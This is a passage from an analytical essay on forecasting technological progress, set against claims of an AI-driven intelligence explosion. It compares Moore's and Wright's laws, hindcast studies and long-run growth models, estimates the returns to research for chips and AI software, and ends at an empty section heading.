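A brief cut would be even harder to detect, because progress in this model depends on all the research done so far. When effort grows by 7 per cent a year, that total equals about 14 years of research at the current pace. If chipmakers cut research by a fifth for one year and then returned it to its old path, they would fall only about ten weeks behind.

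Another problem with the estimate of r is that Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate for density in the underlying figures. This assumption is reasonable for measuring a long decline in research productivity, but it removes the ups and downs that might show whether chips improved faster after a burst of hiring.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Technology forecasters have the same difficulty with two well-known laws. They use the name "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

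cost = B e^(−mt).

Here t is time, m is the rate of decline and B sets the scale. Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It relates cost to cumulative production x, the total number of units ever made:

cost = B x^(−w).

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production lowers a product's cost by the same percentage. People often explain this as learning by doing. Cumulative production can also be treated as a rough proxy for all the effort that has gone into a product, so Wright's law closely resembles the model in which research effort drives progress.

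Sahal noticed in 1979 that Wright's law and Moore's law can be impossible to tell apart. If cumulative production x grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(gt), then Wright's law makes cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. Conversely, replacing time with cumulative production in Moore's law gives Wright's law, with w = m/g.

For transistors, for example, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated that cumulative production grew by 58.2 per cent a year while cost fell by 49.8 per cent a year, both compounded continuously. They put w, the exponent in Wright's law, at 0.849, which implies that cost falls by 0.849 × 58.2, or 49.4, per cent a year, almost exactly the measured rate. Over ten years, Moore's law with these numbers gives a 146-fold fall in cost, and Wright's law a 140-fold fall.

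If cumulative production had grown only half as fast, Moore's law would still give a 146-fold fall over ten years, but Wright's law would give only a 12-fold fall. Two laws that describe the past almost identically can therefore make very different forecasts once production grows at a different rate.

The estimate of r has the same form as Sahal's w. It is the growth rate of chip density divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is about 5. The ratio would be the same if density had risen for reasons unrelated to chipmakers' research, but then speeding up that research would not make density rise faster. People have excellent reasons to think that engineers make chips better, but those reasons come from knowing how engineers work and don't show that the ratio measures the engineers' effect correctly.

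Causation can also run the other way. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so cumulative production may rise because costs fell. Research budgets may likewise rise because of progress, since revenue from chips that sold well paid for more engineers.

### Forecasts from the past

In a hindcast, the forecaster uses only the data up to some past date and scores the forecast against what came later. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record.

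Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six laws for predicting costs on past data from 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data before a given date, forecast the costs after it and measured the errors on a logarithmic scale, then repeated this for other dates.

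| Law | What cost depends on | Performance in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production one year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind Wright, slightly worse over long periods |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse over long periods |
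| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Good fit to past data, large and erratic forecast errors |

The choice of law made little difference to the errors, which varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Sahal's result explains why Moore's law and Wright's law performed similarly. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w were close to m/g. Nagy and colleagues concluded that separating the laws would require more technologies whose production did not grow exponentially than their database contained.

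Nordhaus's law failed badly enough to be dropped from the main comparison, although it is the one meant to separate the effect of learning from the passage of time. The transistor figures show how this can happen. The average fall in cost is consistent with a w of 0.849 and no time trend, a w of zero and a time trend that lowers costs by about 50 per cent a year, or a w of 2 and a time trend that raises costs by about 67 per cent a year. Small random variations in the data can determine which combination a regression produces, and the forecasts then go wrong as soon as production growth changes.

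In hindcasts of 51 products, Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying it with the true future production figures, but it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. They showed mathematically that the two laws have the same expected error when cumulative production grows at a constant rate. Erratic growth would help Wright's law by letting forecasters measure w more precisely.

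But cumulative production usually grows smoothly even when annual production is erratic, because adding up many years evens out the fluctuations. For primary aluminium, growth in annual production has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, compared with only 4 for growth in cumulative production. Cumulative research effort is also a running total, so the same smoothing hides changes in research budgets.

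Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, focused on how far ahead a trend can be trusted. They modeled Moore's law as a random walk with drift, in which cost falls each year by an average percentage plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. They used only six years of data for each forecast, which let them make 8,212 forecasts for 53 technologies.

In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error for a forecast τ (tau) years ahead is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where m is now the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from future shocks and the τ²/m term from misjudging the trend. When m is 5, the total is 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 100 for a 20-year forecast, so the typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years. Misjudging the trend accounts for four-fifths of the squared error at 20 years.

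The actual forecast errors grew with time much as the model predicted, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that tend to continue into the following year. This is good evidence that cost trends persist and that forecasters can estimate their own uncertainty. However, the sample makes trend forecasting look slightly more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear power, because these had shown no significant improvement over the whole period, which a forecaster at the time could not have known.

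Other hindcasts don't show a consistent bias. Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that technologies improved more slowly than the trend implied in forecasts more than 11 years ahead. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of six energy technologies in which both experts and statistical models tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

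The same review describes a hindcast in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processors' transistor counts up to 2014 and forecast the counts up to 2018. All the later counts fell within the forecast's range of error, but four years is too short to distinguish the calendar trend from the rival model. Even if chipmakers had held their research effort at its 2014 level, the model with r at 5 would have predicted a density in 2018 only about 15 per cent below the trend.

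A good fit can reveal little about causes, as data on rocket launches show. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) collected data on 4,405 space launches between 1960 and 2025. Wright's law explains 79 per cent of the variation in the average cost of launching a kilogram, and Moore's law explains 74 per cent. In the Wright's law fit, the cost falls by about 21 per cent with each doubling of the total payload launched.

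Within a single family of rockets, though, each doubling lowered costs by only about 6 per cent. Since 1995, most of the fall in average cost has come from customers moving their payloads to cheaper rockets. Someone who attributed the 21 per cent to learning by doing would greatly overestimate how much building more of the same rocket lowers its cost.

### A war that pulled the causes apart

To separate the effect of production on cost from the effect of time, researchers need production to rise and fall for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. Battlefield needs largely determined orders, so low costs did not drive the rise in production. Production also grew very quickly, levelled off and then fell, so it did not rise steadily with time.

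Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, reached 400 vehicles a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per vehicle kept falling more or less throughout, which counts against the scale of monthly production as the explanation. Either cumulative production or the passage of time could still explain the fall.

Data on one product can't settle the matter, so an earlier version of *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) used 152 monthly series on labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, cost data for more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contract. Overall, it attributes the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a time trend that didn't depend on how much had been produced. The 2022 journal version gives the same rough split.

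The result counts against both laws in their pure form. On these estimates, a forecast based only on the passage of time would have missed about half of the average fall in costs, and so would one based only on cumulative production. Products also varied widely around that average. The B-17 bomber is a difficult case for Wright's law, because an earlier study of Boeing's Seattle plant found that productivity stopped rising when the plant scaled back production.

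"Experience" is still a broad label, because Lafond and colleagues say that their wartime data can't be used to separate learning by doing from research or anything else that grew along with production. They cite work on Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the war. Better data on equipment showed that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning by doing in those yards. Equipment was also one of the possible bottlenecks in chip research.

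Suppose the same even split applied to chips. Research effort would account for half of the 35 per cent annual growth in density, and r would fall from 5 to 2.5. Progress would still accelerate once researchers ran on the chips. r would fall to 1 only if the time trend accounted for four-fifths of the growth. Wartime factories mostly made existing products, so the split for chips could easily differ in either direction.

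A comparable test for chips would need research spending to rise or fall sharply for an outside reason, such as a government programme, and stay at the new level for several years. It would measure the effect of more research, but not the effect of researchers who think faster.

### Trends or causes?

Because the record leaves the causes uncertain, some forecasters rely on patterns they can observe. Psychologists call this the outside view. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by remembering when they finished last year than by imagining this year's shopping in detail. Planners who know a project well are often too optimistic because they, too, imagine it in detail.

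Robin Hanson applied this approach to long-run growth in a 2008 blog post that Yudkowsky quotes. Hanson counted perhaps four earlier transitions to much faster growth: the arrival of animal brains, of humans, of farming and of industry. From their timing, he inferred that another might be due, after which the economy's doubling time would be between a week and a month. An outside view can therefore predict much faster growth instead of extending Moore's law unchanged.

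Hanson thought it was "way too easy" to invent new theories and abstractions. He wanted people to test them on nearby cases with plenty of evidence before applying them to the distant future. By this standard, counting transistors is better than estimating "difficulty".

Yudkowsky answers with the Lucas critique, named after economist Robert Lucas. Economists had long observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. But they observed it while the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the bank accepted more inflation to push unemployment down further, employers and workers began to expect the inflation, and the old pattern shifted.

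The pattern was real, but it depended on a policy that changed. Lucas concluded that economists should model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Similarly, Moore's law held while humans did the research, and it may not hold if AI does the research instead.

Hindcasts don't settle this dispute. They show that trends usually continue, which favours Hanson's caution, but humans were doing the work before and after the forecast date in every case. The wartime data come closer to a test because one of the causes changed abruptly, and the calendar trend then missed about half of what happened.

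Hanson's demand for nearby tests is fair. The idea of rising difficulty partly meets it, because Bloom and colleagues used one method to measure rising difficulty in several fields, expressing it as the exponent β. But their estimates range from 0.2 for chips to 7.2 for one measure of corn research, which is too wide a range to provide a default value for a new field such as AI research.

The Lucas critique also applies to the retrodiction argument itself, because the historical returns to research, r, may not hold once AIs replace human researchers. These returns equal λ/β, where λ measures how well researchers work in parallel, and all the data on λ come from human teams. If λ is 1 for humans and β is 0.2, r is 5. If copies of one AI kept having the same ideas and their λ was only 0.15, r would fall to 0.75, and adding copies would not make growth accelerate. Faster minds might avoid that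 duplication.

Yudkowsky's second complaint about the outside view is that everyone picks a different set of comparable cases. Kurzweil compares the arrival of superhuman AI with earlier decades of Moore's law, and Hanson compares it with farming and industry. Someone in an online discussion compared it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had "a 0% success rate". The Christmas shopping result holds because one year's shopping closely resembles the next.

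People who build causal models also disagree about which causes to include. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks this kind of disagreement is easier to make progress on, because the two sides can compare how simple their proposed causes are and check them against evidence. He also concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. Even Nordhaus's law, which has only two causes, was too complicated for the records that Nagy and colleagues had.

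### When does a good fit count as evidence?

A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data. The higher one model's likelihood is relative to another's, the more the data favour it. If two models assign the data the same probability, the data leave their relative odds unchanged. Someone who initially thought progress was nine times as likely to depend on researchers' time as on calendar time should still think so after 43 years of Moore's law.

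The historical record can be decisive when rival models assign it different likelihoods. It rules out an r of 1 or less unless chipmakers had a great deal of outside help, because no plausible error in counting transistors could make an 18-fold rise in density look like a three-million-fold one.

A model that could have fitted many different records gains less support from fitting this one. Suppose one model allows doubling times from 1.5 to 2.5 years and another allows anything from 0.5 to 20.5 years, with every value in each range equally likely. A doubling time of two years fits both, but the wider model spreads its probability over a range 20 times as large, so the observation favours the narrower model by 20 to 1. Setting the wider model's doubling time to two years after seeing the data doesn't change that ratio.

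The narrower model has that advantage only if nobody chose its range after seeing the outcome. Philosophers of science distinguish predicting data from accommodating them, which means building a model to fit data that are already known. A model built this way can be true, but it risks overfitting, where the modeller keeps adjusting the curve until it follows accidents in the data as well as the underlying pattern. Hindcasts expose overfitting by testing the curve against later data that had no influence on it, and Nordhaus's law failed such a test.

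Yudkowsky took his exponential research curve from Moore's law, so its fit to Moore's law does little to support it. This doesn't defeat his argument, which is mainly against a rival model. A sceptic who already knows the record can choose any r up to 1 and any scale, and the rival model still falls far short of the observed growth. Its failure therefore counts against it even though the test was done after the fact.

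The historical record can't count against a curve that breaks suddenly when AI arrives, so the objection to such a curve has to be that the break was implausible to begin with. More data on human engineers could strengthen that objection only by showing how often breaks occur.

### A difficulty curve fitted after the fact

Smooth curves can cause problems too, because many of them fit the same totals. The estimate that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last comes from two totals, the 18-fold rise in effort and the roughly 21.5 doublings in density. The table compares three curves that match both, all with λ at 1 and density doubling steadily every two years. In the "steady" curve, research rises by the same percentage with each doubling. In the other two, the percentage increase starts at zero and grows, on a logarithmic scale, in proportion to either the number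 of doublings so far or its fourth power.

| How the extra research per doubling changes | Rise in effort, 1971 to 1992 | Extra research for the latest doubling in 2014 | Further doublings before each needs twice the research of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | About 4-fold | 14% | It never does |
| Rises in a straight line | About 2-fold | 31% | About 34 |
| Rises with the fourth power | About 1.1-fold | 96% | Less than one |

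Once each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the last, AI researchers who run on the chips start to slow down. This never happens on the steady curve. On the straight-line curve, it happens only after chips have improved another 17 billion-fold, so an enormous explosion would come first. On the fourth-power curve, AI researchers who took over in 2014 would hardly speed up, even though the curve follows one short formula and has no break.

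The two totals therefore can't rule out every smooth curve that averts an explosion. Yearly research budgets could test these curves much better. The fourth-power curve requires chipmakers to have raised their research by only about a tenth between 1971 and 1992, then more than 16-fold over the next 22 years. Such a small early rise is hard to believe, since the personal computer appeared in that period. The straight-line curve is harder to dismiss because it requires research effort to have doubled by 1992 and then grown almost ninefold, and the estimates of that effort are rough.

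A hindcast would be a fairer test than comparing totals. Someone could fit each difficulty curve to the data up to 1992, give it chipmakers' actual research effort after that year, and see how well it forecasts density in each later year. This would require yearly density measurements instead of the assumed constant growth rate.

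## Do models that predict an explosion pass the same test?

A model with accelerating feedback has to fit the past too. If growth was already feeding on itself, the growth rate should have risen, so the model has to explain every long period of steady growth. Economists have debated this mostly for the world economy, where estimates of population and output go back 12,000 years or more. The data on chips cover a shorter period but are much better.

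### More people, more ideas

The standard mechanism comes from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combines two assumptions. The first is that a larger population improves technology faster for everyone, because ideas are nonrival. The second is that technology limited population for most of history, so better farming led to more people rather than higher incomes.

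Let P be the size of the population. If technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to P, and population keeps pace with technology, then

dP/dt = cP², with the solution P = 1/(c(T − t)).

This is hyperbolic growth. Each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before, and the population becomes infinite at time T. Chip speed grows in the same way when the designers run on the chips they design and each doubling takes a fixed amount of work.

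Kremer found that population growth had been roughly proportional to population over most of history. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change. Because these societies had different populations during the same centuries, comparing them helps separate the effect of population from the effect of time, which world population totals alone can't do.

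In 1960, the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. Their curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020) writes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that they evidently chose the date tongue in cheek. But the curve also failed as a forecast, because the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

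### Testing each period against the one before

Total output has slowed less than population. In a technical companion paper, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. With y for output, the model is roughly

growth rate = s y^B + δ + random shocks.

The exponent B sets how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. Growth is steady if B is 0 and follows Kremer's rule if B is 1, but with any value above 0 the modeled economy eventually becomes infinite. The constant s sets the scale, and δ covers steady losses such as forgotten techniques. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars, and their effects carry forward because a shock that delays an invention also delays whatever people would have built on it.

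Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output takes about 32 per cent less time than the last. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. In half of the simulations that start from 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047.

Roodman then ran a harder test, a kind of hindcast. For each observation from 1600 on, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths forward and calculated the percentile at which the real figure fell among them. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100.

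Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. If the model were right, three given observations in a row would all be above the 90th percentile only once in 1,000 times. The industrial revolution was therefore faster than earlier acceleration implied. Observations since 1960 have been low, and Roodman points to four low values since 1990.

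The recent miss is modest. The fitted curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies that output would grow about 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. A chip model with r at 1 or less misses the record by a factor of more than 100,000. But the explosive model's miss concerns its central claim, that a larger economy grows faster.

Other versions do worse. When Roodman fitted the model to output per person instead of total output, output per person became infinite by 6600 BCE in the typical simulation starting in 10,000 BCE. When he fitted total output from a million years ago, the model implied a 97.8 per cent chance that humanity would never take off. He suggests that this may be a selection effect, since only a civilisation that took off could produce such a paper, or that the model is incomplete, which he says it surely is.

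American output per person is the closest parallel to Moore's law. It has grown very steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 per cent a year, while the economy has become vastly larger.

### Did falling fertility break the loop?

The usual reply is that the feedback broke when extra output stopped leading to more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the same growth theory explains both the long acceleration and the 150 years of steady growth, once it accounts for the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries develop. For most of the past 10,000 years, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas. Later, families spent higher incomes on things other than having more children. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

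This is the semi-endogenous model again, applied to the whole economy. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that such a model gives no reason to expect growth to have risen since 1880, but that growth can accelerate in the model if more output also leads to more people.

Falling returns to research need not stop that acceleration by themselves, because output also pays for people, skills and machinery. In Roodman's example with several inputs, constant output remains unstable unless research gets harder much faster than it seems to. The exponent for this effect would have to be about three times the one he derives from American data.

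The fertility explanation relies on a break that demographers have measured, in a link that Kremer's mechanism already contained. That distinguishes it from the convenient kind of break that believers in an explosion refuse to allow in a difficulty curve, although a sceptic might call the two the same. Kremer adjusted his own model for the fertility break, as a commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes.

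The timing fits less well. American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, but growth in output per person hardly changed. If population were the only source of new ideas, growth in output per person should have slowed. Research effort could explain why it didn't, because Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort grew much faster than population. But then growth stayed steady only because the share of people in research rose at about the right pace, which the theory doesn't explain.

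The repaired model predicts that growth would accelerate again if output could once more be turned into researchers. AI that does research would allow this, since money can buy more of it. Recent steady growth is no evidence for this forecast and only weak evidence against it, because output was not being turned into researchers during that period.

### Steady growth with a few jumps

In a rival account, the growth rate was steady most of the time and jumped occasionally. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) models two million years of world output as a sum of exponential curves, the main ones corresponding to toolmaking, farming and industry. All the curves are present from the beginning, but the faster-growing ones start much smaller and add little to the total until they catch up.

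Suppose a new kind of production makes up 1 per cent of an economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else barely grows. The new production takes about a century to become as large as the rest. Total growth speeds up during that century and then settles at the new rate. The steady growth of the industrial era therefore needs no special explanation in Hanson's account.

The drawback is that nobody could have predicted the next mode. An economist in 1600 who fitted the farming mode perfectly could not have measured the industrial one. Hanson's forecast of another, much faster mode also extrapolates from very little, since three modes give only two jumps. His account doesn't rule out runaway growth either. Roodman pointed out, in a reply to a critic of hyperbolic growth, that if each revolution brings the next one sooner, the sequence also heads towards infinity.

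That critic, Ben Garfinkel, spent a long time examining the ancient figures. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he found very little support for the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a single transition around the industrial revolution fits at least as well.

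The ancient evidence is sensitive to errors in the population estimates. DeLong (1998) gives a world population of about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table shows how the doubling times change if the middle figure is too low by half.

| Population in the year 1 | Average doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Average doubling time, 1 to 1500 | Did growth speed up? |
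|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | About 1,850 years | About 1,130 years | Yes |
| 255 million | About 1,670 years | About 2,040 years | No, it slowed |

An error of that size is possible. Garfinkel used population data up to 1700 and put B between about −0.2 and 0.5, so the data were compatible with both steady growth and values close to Roodman's estimate for population, about 0.5. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly argued against a B of 1, when any B above 0 is enough for a singularity.

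Even with later data added, a positive B shows only that the growth rate rose at some point, which both sides accept, and not that it kept rising as the economy grew. If the economy had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by 2 per cent a year, a regression on the whole period would still give a B above 0, because the growth rate was higher when the economy was larger.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that figures for the year 1 were too noisy to use. He argued that discarding them removes only one piece of support for continuous acceleration, and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better. He also objected that three exponentials have more adjustable numbers than one hyperbolic curve, so they are more likely to overfit. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would look much like continuous acceleration in the data after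 1500. *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, and the calculation above supports "ambiguous" more than "reasonable".

### Were chips already improving themselves?

The same test applies to Tim Tyler's objection that Moore's law is already recursive. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post, also attributes continued progress partly to engineers' use of computers to design and manufacture the next ones. If that feedback loop was strong, doubling times should have shrunk.

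How much doubling times should have shrunk depends on how quickly research got harder. The estimate that each doubling of chip density took 14 per cent more research than the last already includes the help engineers got from their computers. If computers had fully offset the rising difficulty, each doubling would have taken the same amount of research. Research effort was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971, so density would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014 instead of every two years. If computers had more than offset the difficulty, density would have doubled even faster.

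The measured record of computing shows no such explosion. Progress slowed after 2000, and the one large speed-up came around the Second World War, before engineers had electronic computers to help them.

One study seems to point the other way. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six data series on storing, transmitting and computing with information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In the working-paper version, they report that steady exponential growth is statistically inconsistent with all six. The trends were superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rose over time.

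This is good evidence against one fixed growth rate since the nineteenth century, but much weaker evidence that computers were improving themselves. Most of the series begin decades before computers could have helped design anything. A jump from mechanical to electronic machines can also make a long series look superexponential, for the same reason that an industrial revolution can produce a positive B. Research effort that grows at an increasing rate can make a series look superexponential too. The data came from a collection published in 2006, before the slowdown of the mid-2010s. Nagy and colleagues questioned whether the trends could last.

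Moore's law could have held steady even if computers contributed a lot to the research. If each doubling of computing power raised an engineer's output by 41 per cent, the case in which r is 1.4, the problems would have become about 60 per cent harder with each doubling, and computers would have offset most of that increase. In this case, progress would still accelerate if AI took over the research.

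The chip record therefore rules out a feedback loop that was already strong enough to overcome rising difficulty while people did the research. It is much weaker evidence about a loop in which the researchers, as well as their tools, are AIs running on chips.

### Running AI 2027 backwards

The same test came up in a 2025 dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published that April. Its timelines model used the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

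If the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. By the same rule, the doubling ten steps earlier should have taken about 13 months, and the ten before the present should have taken seven years altogether. At a constant four and a half months each, they would have taken less than four years. The blogger titotal complained that the accelerating curves fitted past data badly when he ran them backwards. He also criticised the speed-up in research that the model attributed to existing AI systems.

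Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the corrections but continued to defend acceleration. His group relied mainly on arguments other than the shape of the past curve. An AI that could complete tasks of any length would have an unlimited task length, which steady doubling never reaches in a finite time. The group also expected the step from one-year to two-year tasks to require fewer new skills than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. These are reasons to expect the curve to bend at some point, but they don't establish when. If the bend is still in the future, past data would show no acceleration to support the forecast.

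The group's next model, released in December 2025, predicted full automation of coding about three years later than the April model did, mainly because the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. They kept the feedback but weakened its early stages.

A model of chips can make the same change and fit the record. In Moravec's mixture of human and machine research, if computers contribute a tenth as much as people, the doubling time falls from 24 months to just under 22. Estimates of research effort are far too rough to detect that difference. The failures of accelerating models therefore rule out strong feedback in the past, but not feedback that becomes strong only when machines can do a researcher's whole job. Anyone who forecasts an explosion on that basis has to show separately that machines will reach that point, because the same steady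 doubling would have happened even if they never do.

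## What does the record of AI software research add?

If researchers find an algorithm that does the same work with half the computing power, a company can immediately run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns. A better chip design adds no AI researchers until a factory has made the chips. The record of AI software therefore measures progress that would feed straight back into research. But it is less decisive than the record of chips, because estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1.

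Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call an explosion that needs no new hardware a "software intelligence explosion". In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), they argue that progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1, the same threshold as for researchers who run on their own chips.

Even a fizzle could start with a large jump, because companies could run so many AI researchers at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens per research task of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands.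 The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than current models.

### Measuring r for software

Researchers measure software progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a program needs less computing power to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 700-fold by 2026. As with chips, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, if both rates were roughly constant. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is ln 3 divided by ln 2, or about 1.6.

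An early estimate came from chess, the game Felten used to argue for diminishing returns. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for chess programs at 0.83. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the standard error of that estimate to calculate a 95 per cent interval of 0.53 to 1.12. Chess software therefore probably falls short of the threshold, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

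Other fields gave higher figures. Forethought lists estimates from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress: 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. The image recognition estimate has a 90 per cent interval of 0.8 to 2.4. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. This gives an r of 4, which they advise readers to treat very sceptically.

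Their overall estimate of r for AI software is between 1 and 4. This includes an upward adjustment for improvements made after a model's main training and another for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, each of which could double r. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because in a software explosion researchers would no longer get more computing power for experiments every year. All three adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold.

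The same report puts r at about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. These figures roughly match the value of 5 implied by Bloom and colleagues' data on chip density. Software thus appears to have much lower returns than hardware.

### Three fields and two ways to count research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the exercise for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, and its 90 per cent interval, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one of the three that lies entirely above 1. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning is 0.38 to 2.71.

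They also measured research input by what a company uses. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With computing weighted at two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while the efficiency of language models grew about threefold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of input gives an r of 0.96, about half the figure for language models when input is measured by papers.

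Neither measure counts research effort well. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique called residual connections that came largely from work on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves that work out, but adding every vision paper would include much research that never helped language models. The company figures leave out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic research probably grew more slowly than company research, in which case including it would raise r.

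The output data are just as limited. For each field, the two researchers had only an average rate of software progress, not a yearly series, so they had to assume steady progress. They point out that progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When a field's r comes from dividing one average rate by another, there is no way to check whether r changed over the period.

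Computing power also grew throughout the period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from larger experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing were exactly 1, and labour had a weight of one-third, an explosion on fixed hardware would require r to be above 3. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high.

Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to illustrate how fast progress could accelerate if no such bottleneck existed. Within about 18 months of full automation, software progress would become ten times as fast as it is now. Their calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

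### How fast did efficiency grow?

Staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The table lists several estimates of efficiency growth, collected by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues, and its last column divides each estimate by that rate.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | r if staff grow 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
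| Training language models, only gains that work at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Training language models at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training language models, all gains from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running open models on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| All language-model software together | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The first row comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing power contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for improvements that help equally at any scale. The Transformer, for instance, saves a lot of computing in large training runs but fairly little in small ones.

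Gains like these complicate the test because some of the measured improvement came from using an existing algorithm on a larger computer, which takes no new research. Those gains would end if hardware stopped growing. But a company with a large, fixed stock of chips could still discover algorithms that work best at that size, so an r of 0.1 is too pessimistic as a forecast. The right figure is somewhere between the first and fourth rows, and so is the threshold.

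Much of the disagreement comes from people using "efficiency" to mean different things. Training efficiency lets a company build a better model with the same chips, while running efficiency lets it run more copies of a finished model. The number of AIs doing research depends directly on running efficiency, but most estimates of r use training efficiency because it has the longer record.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

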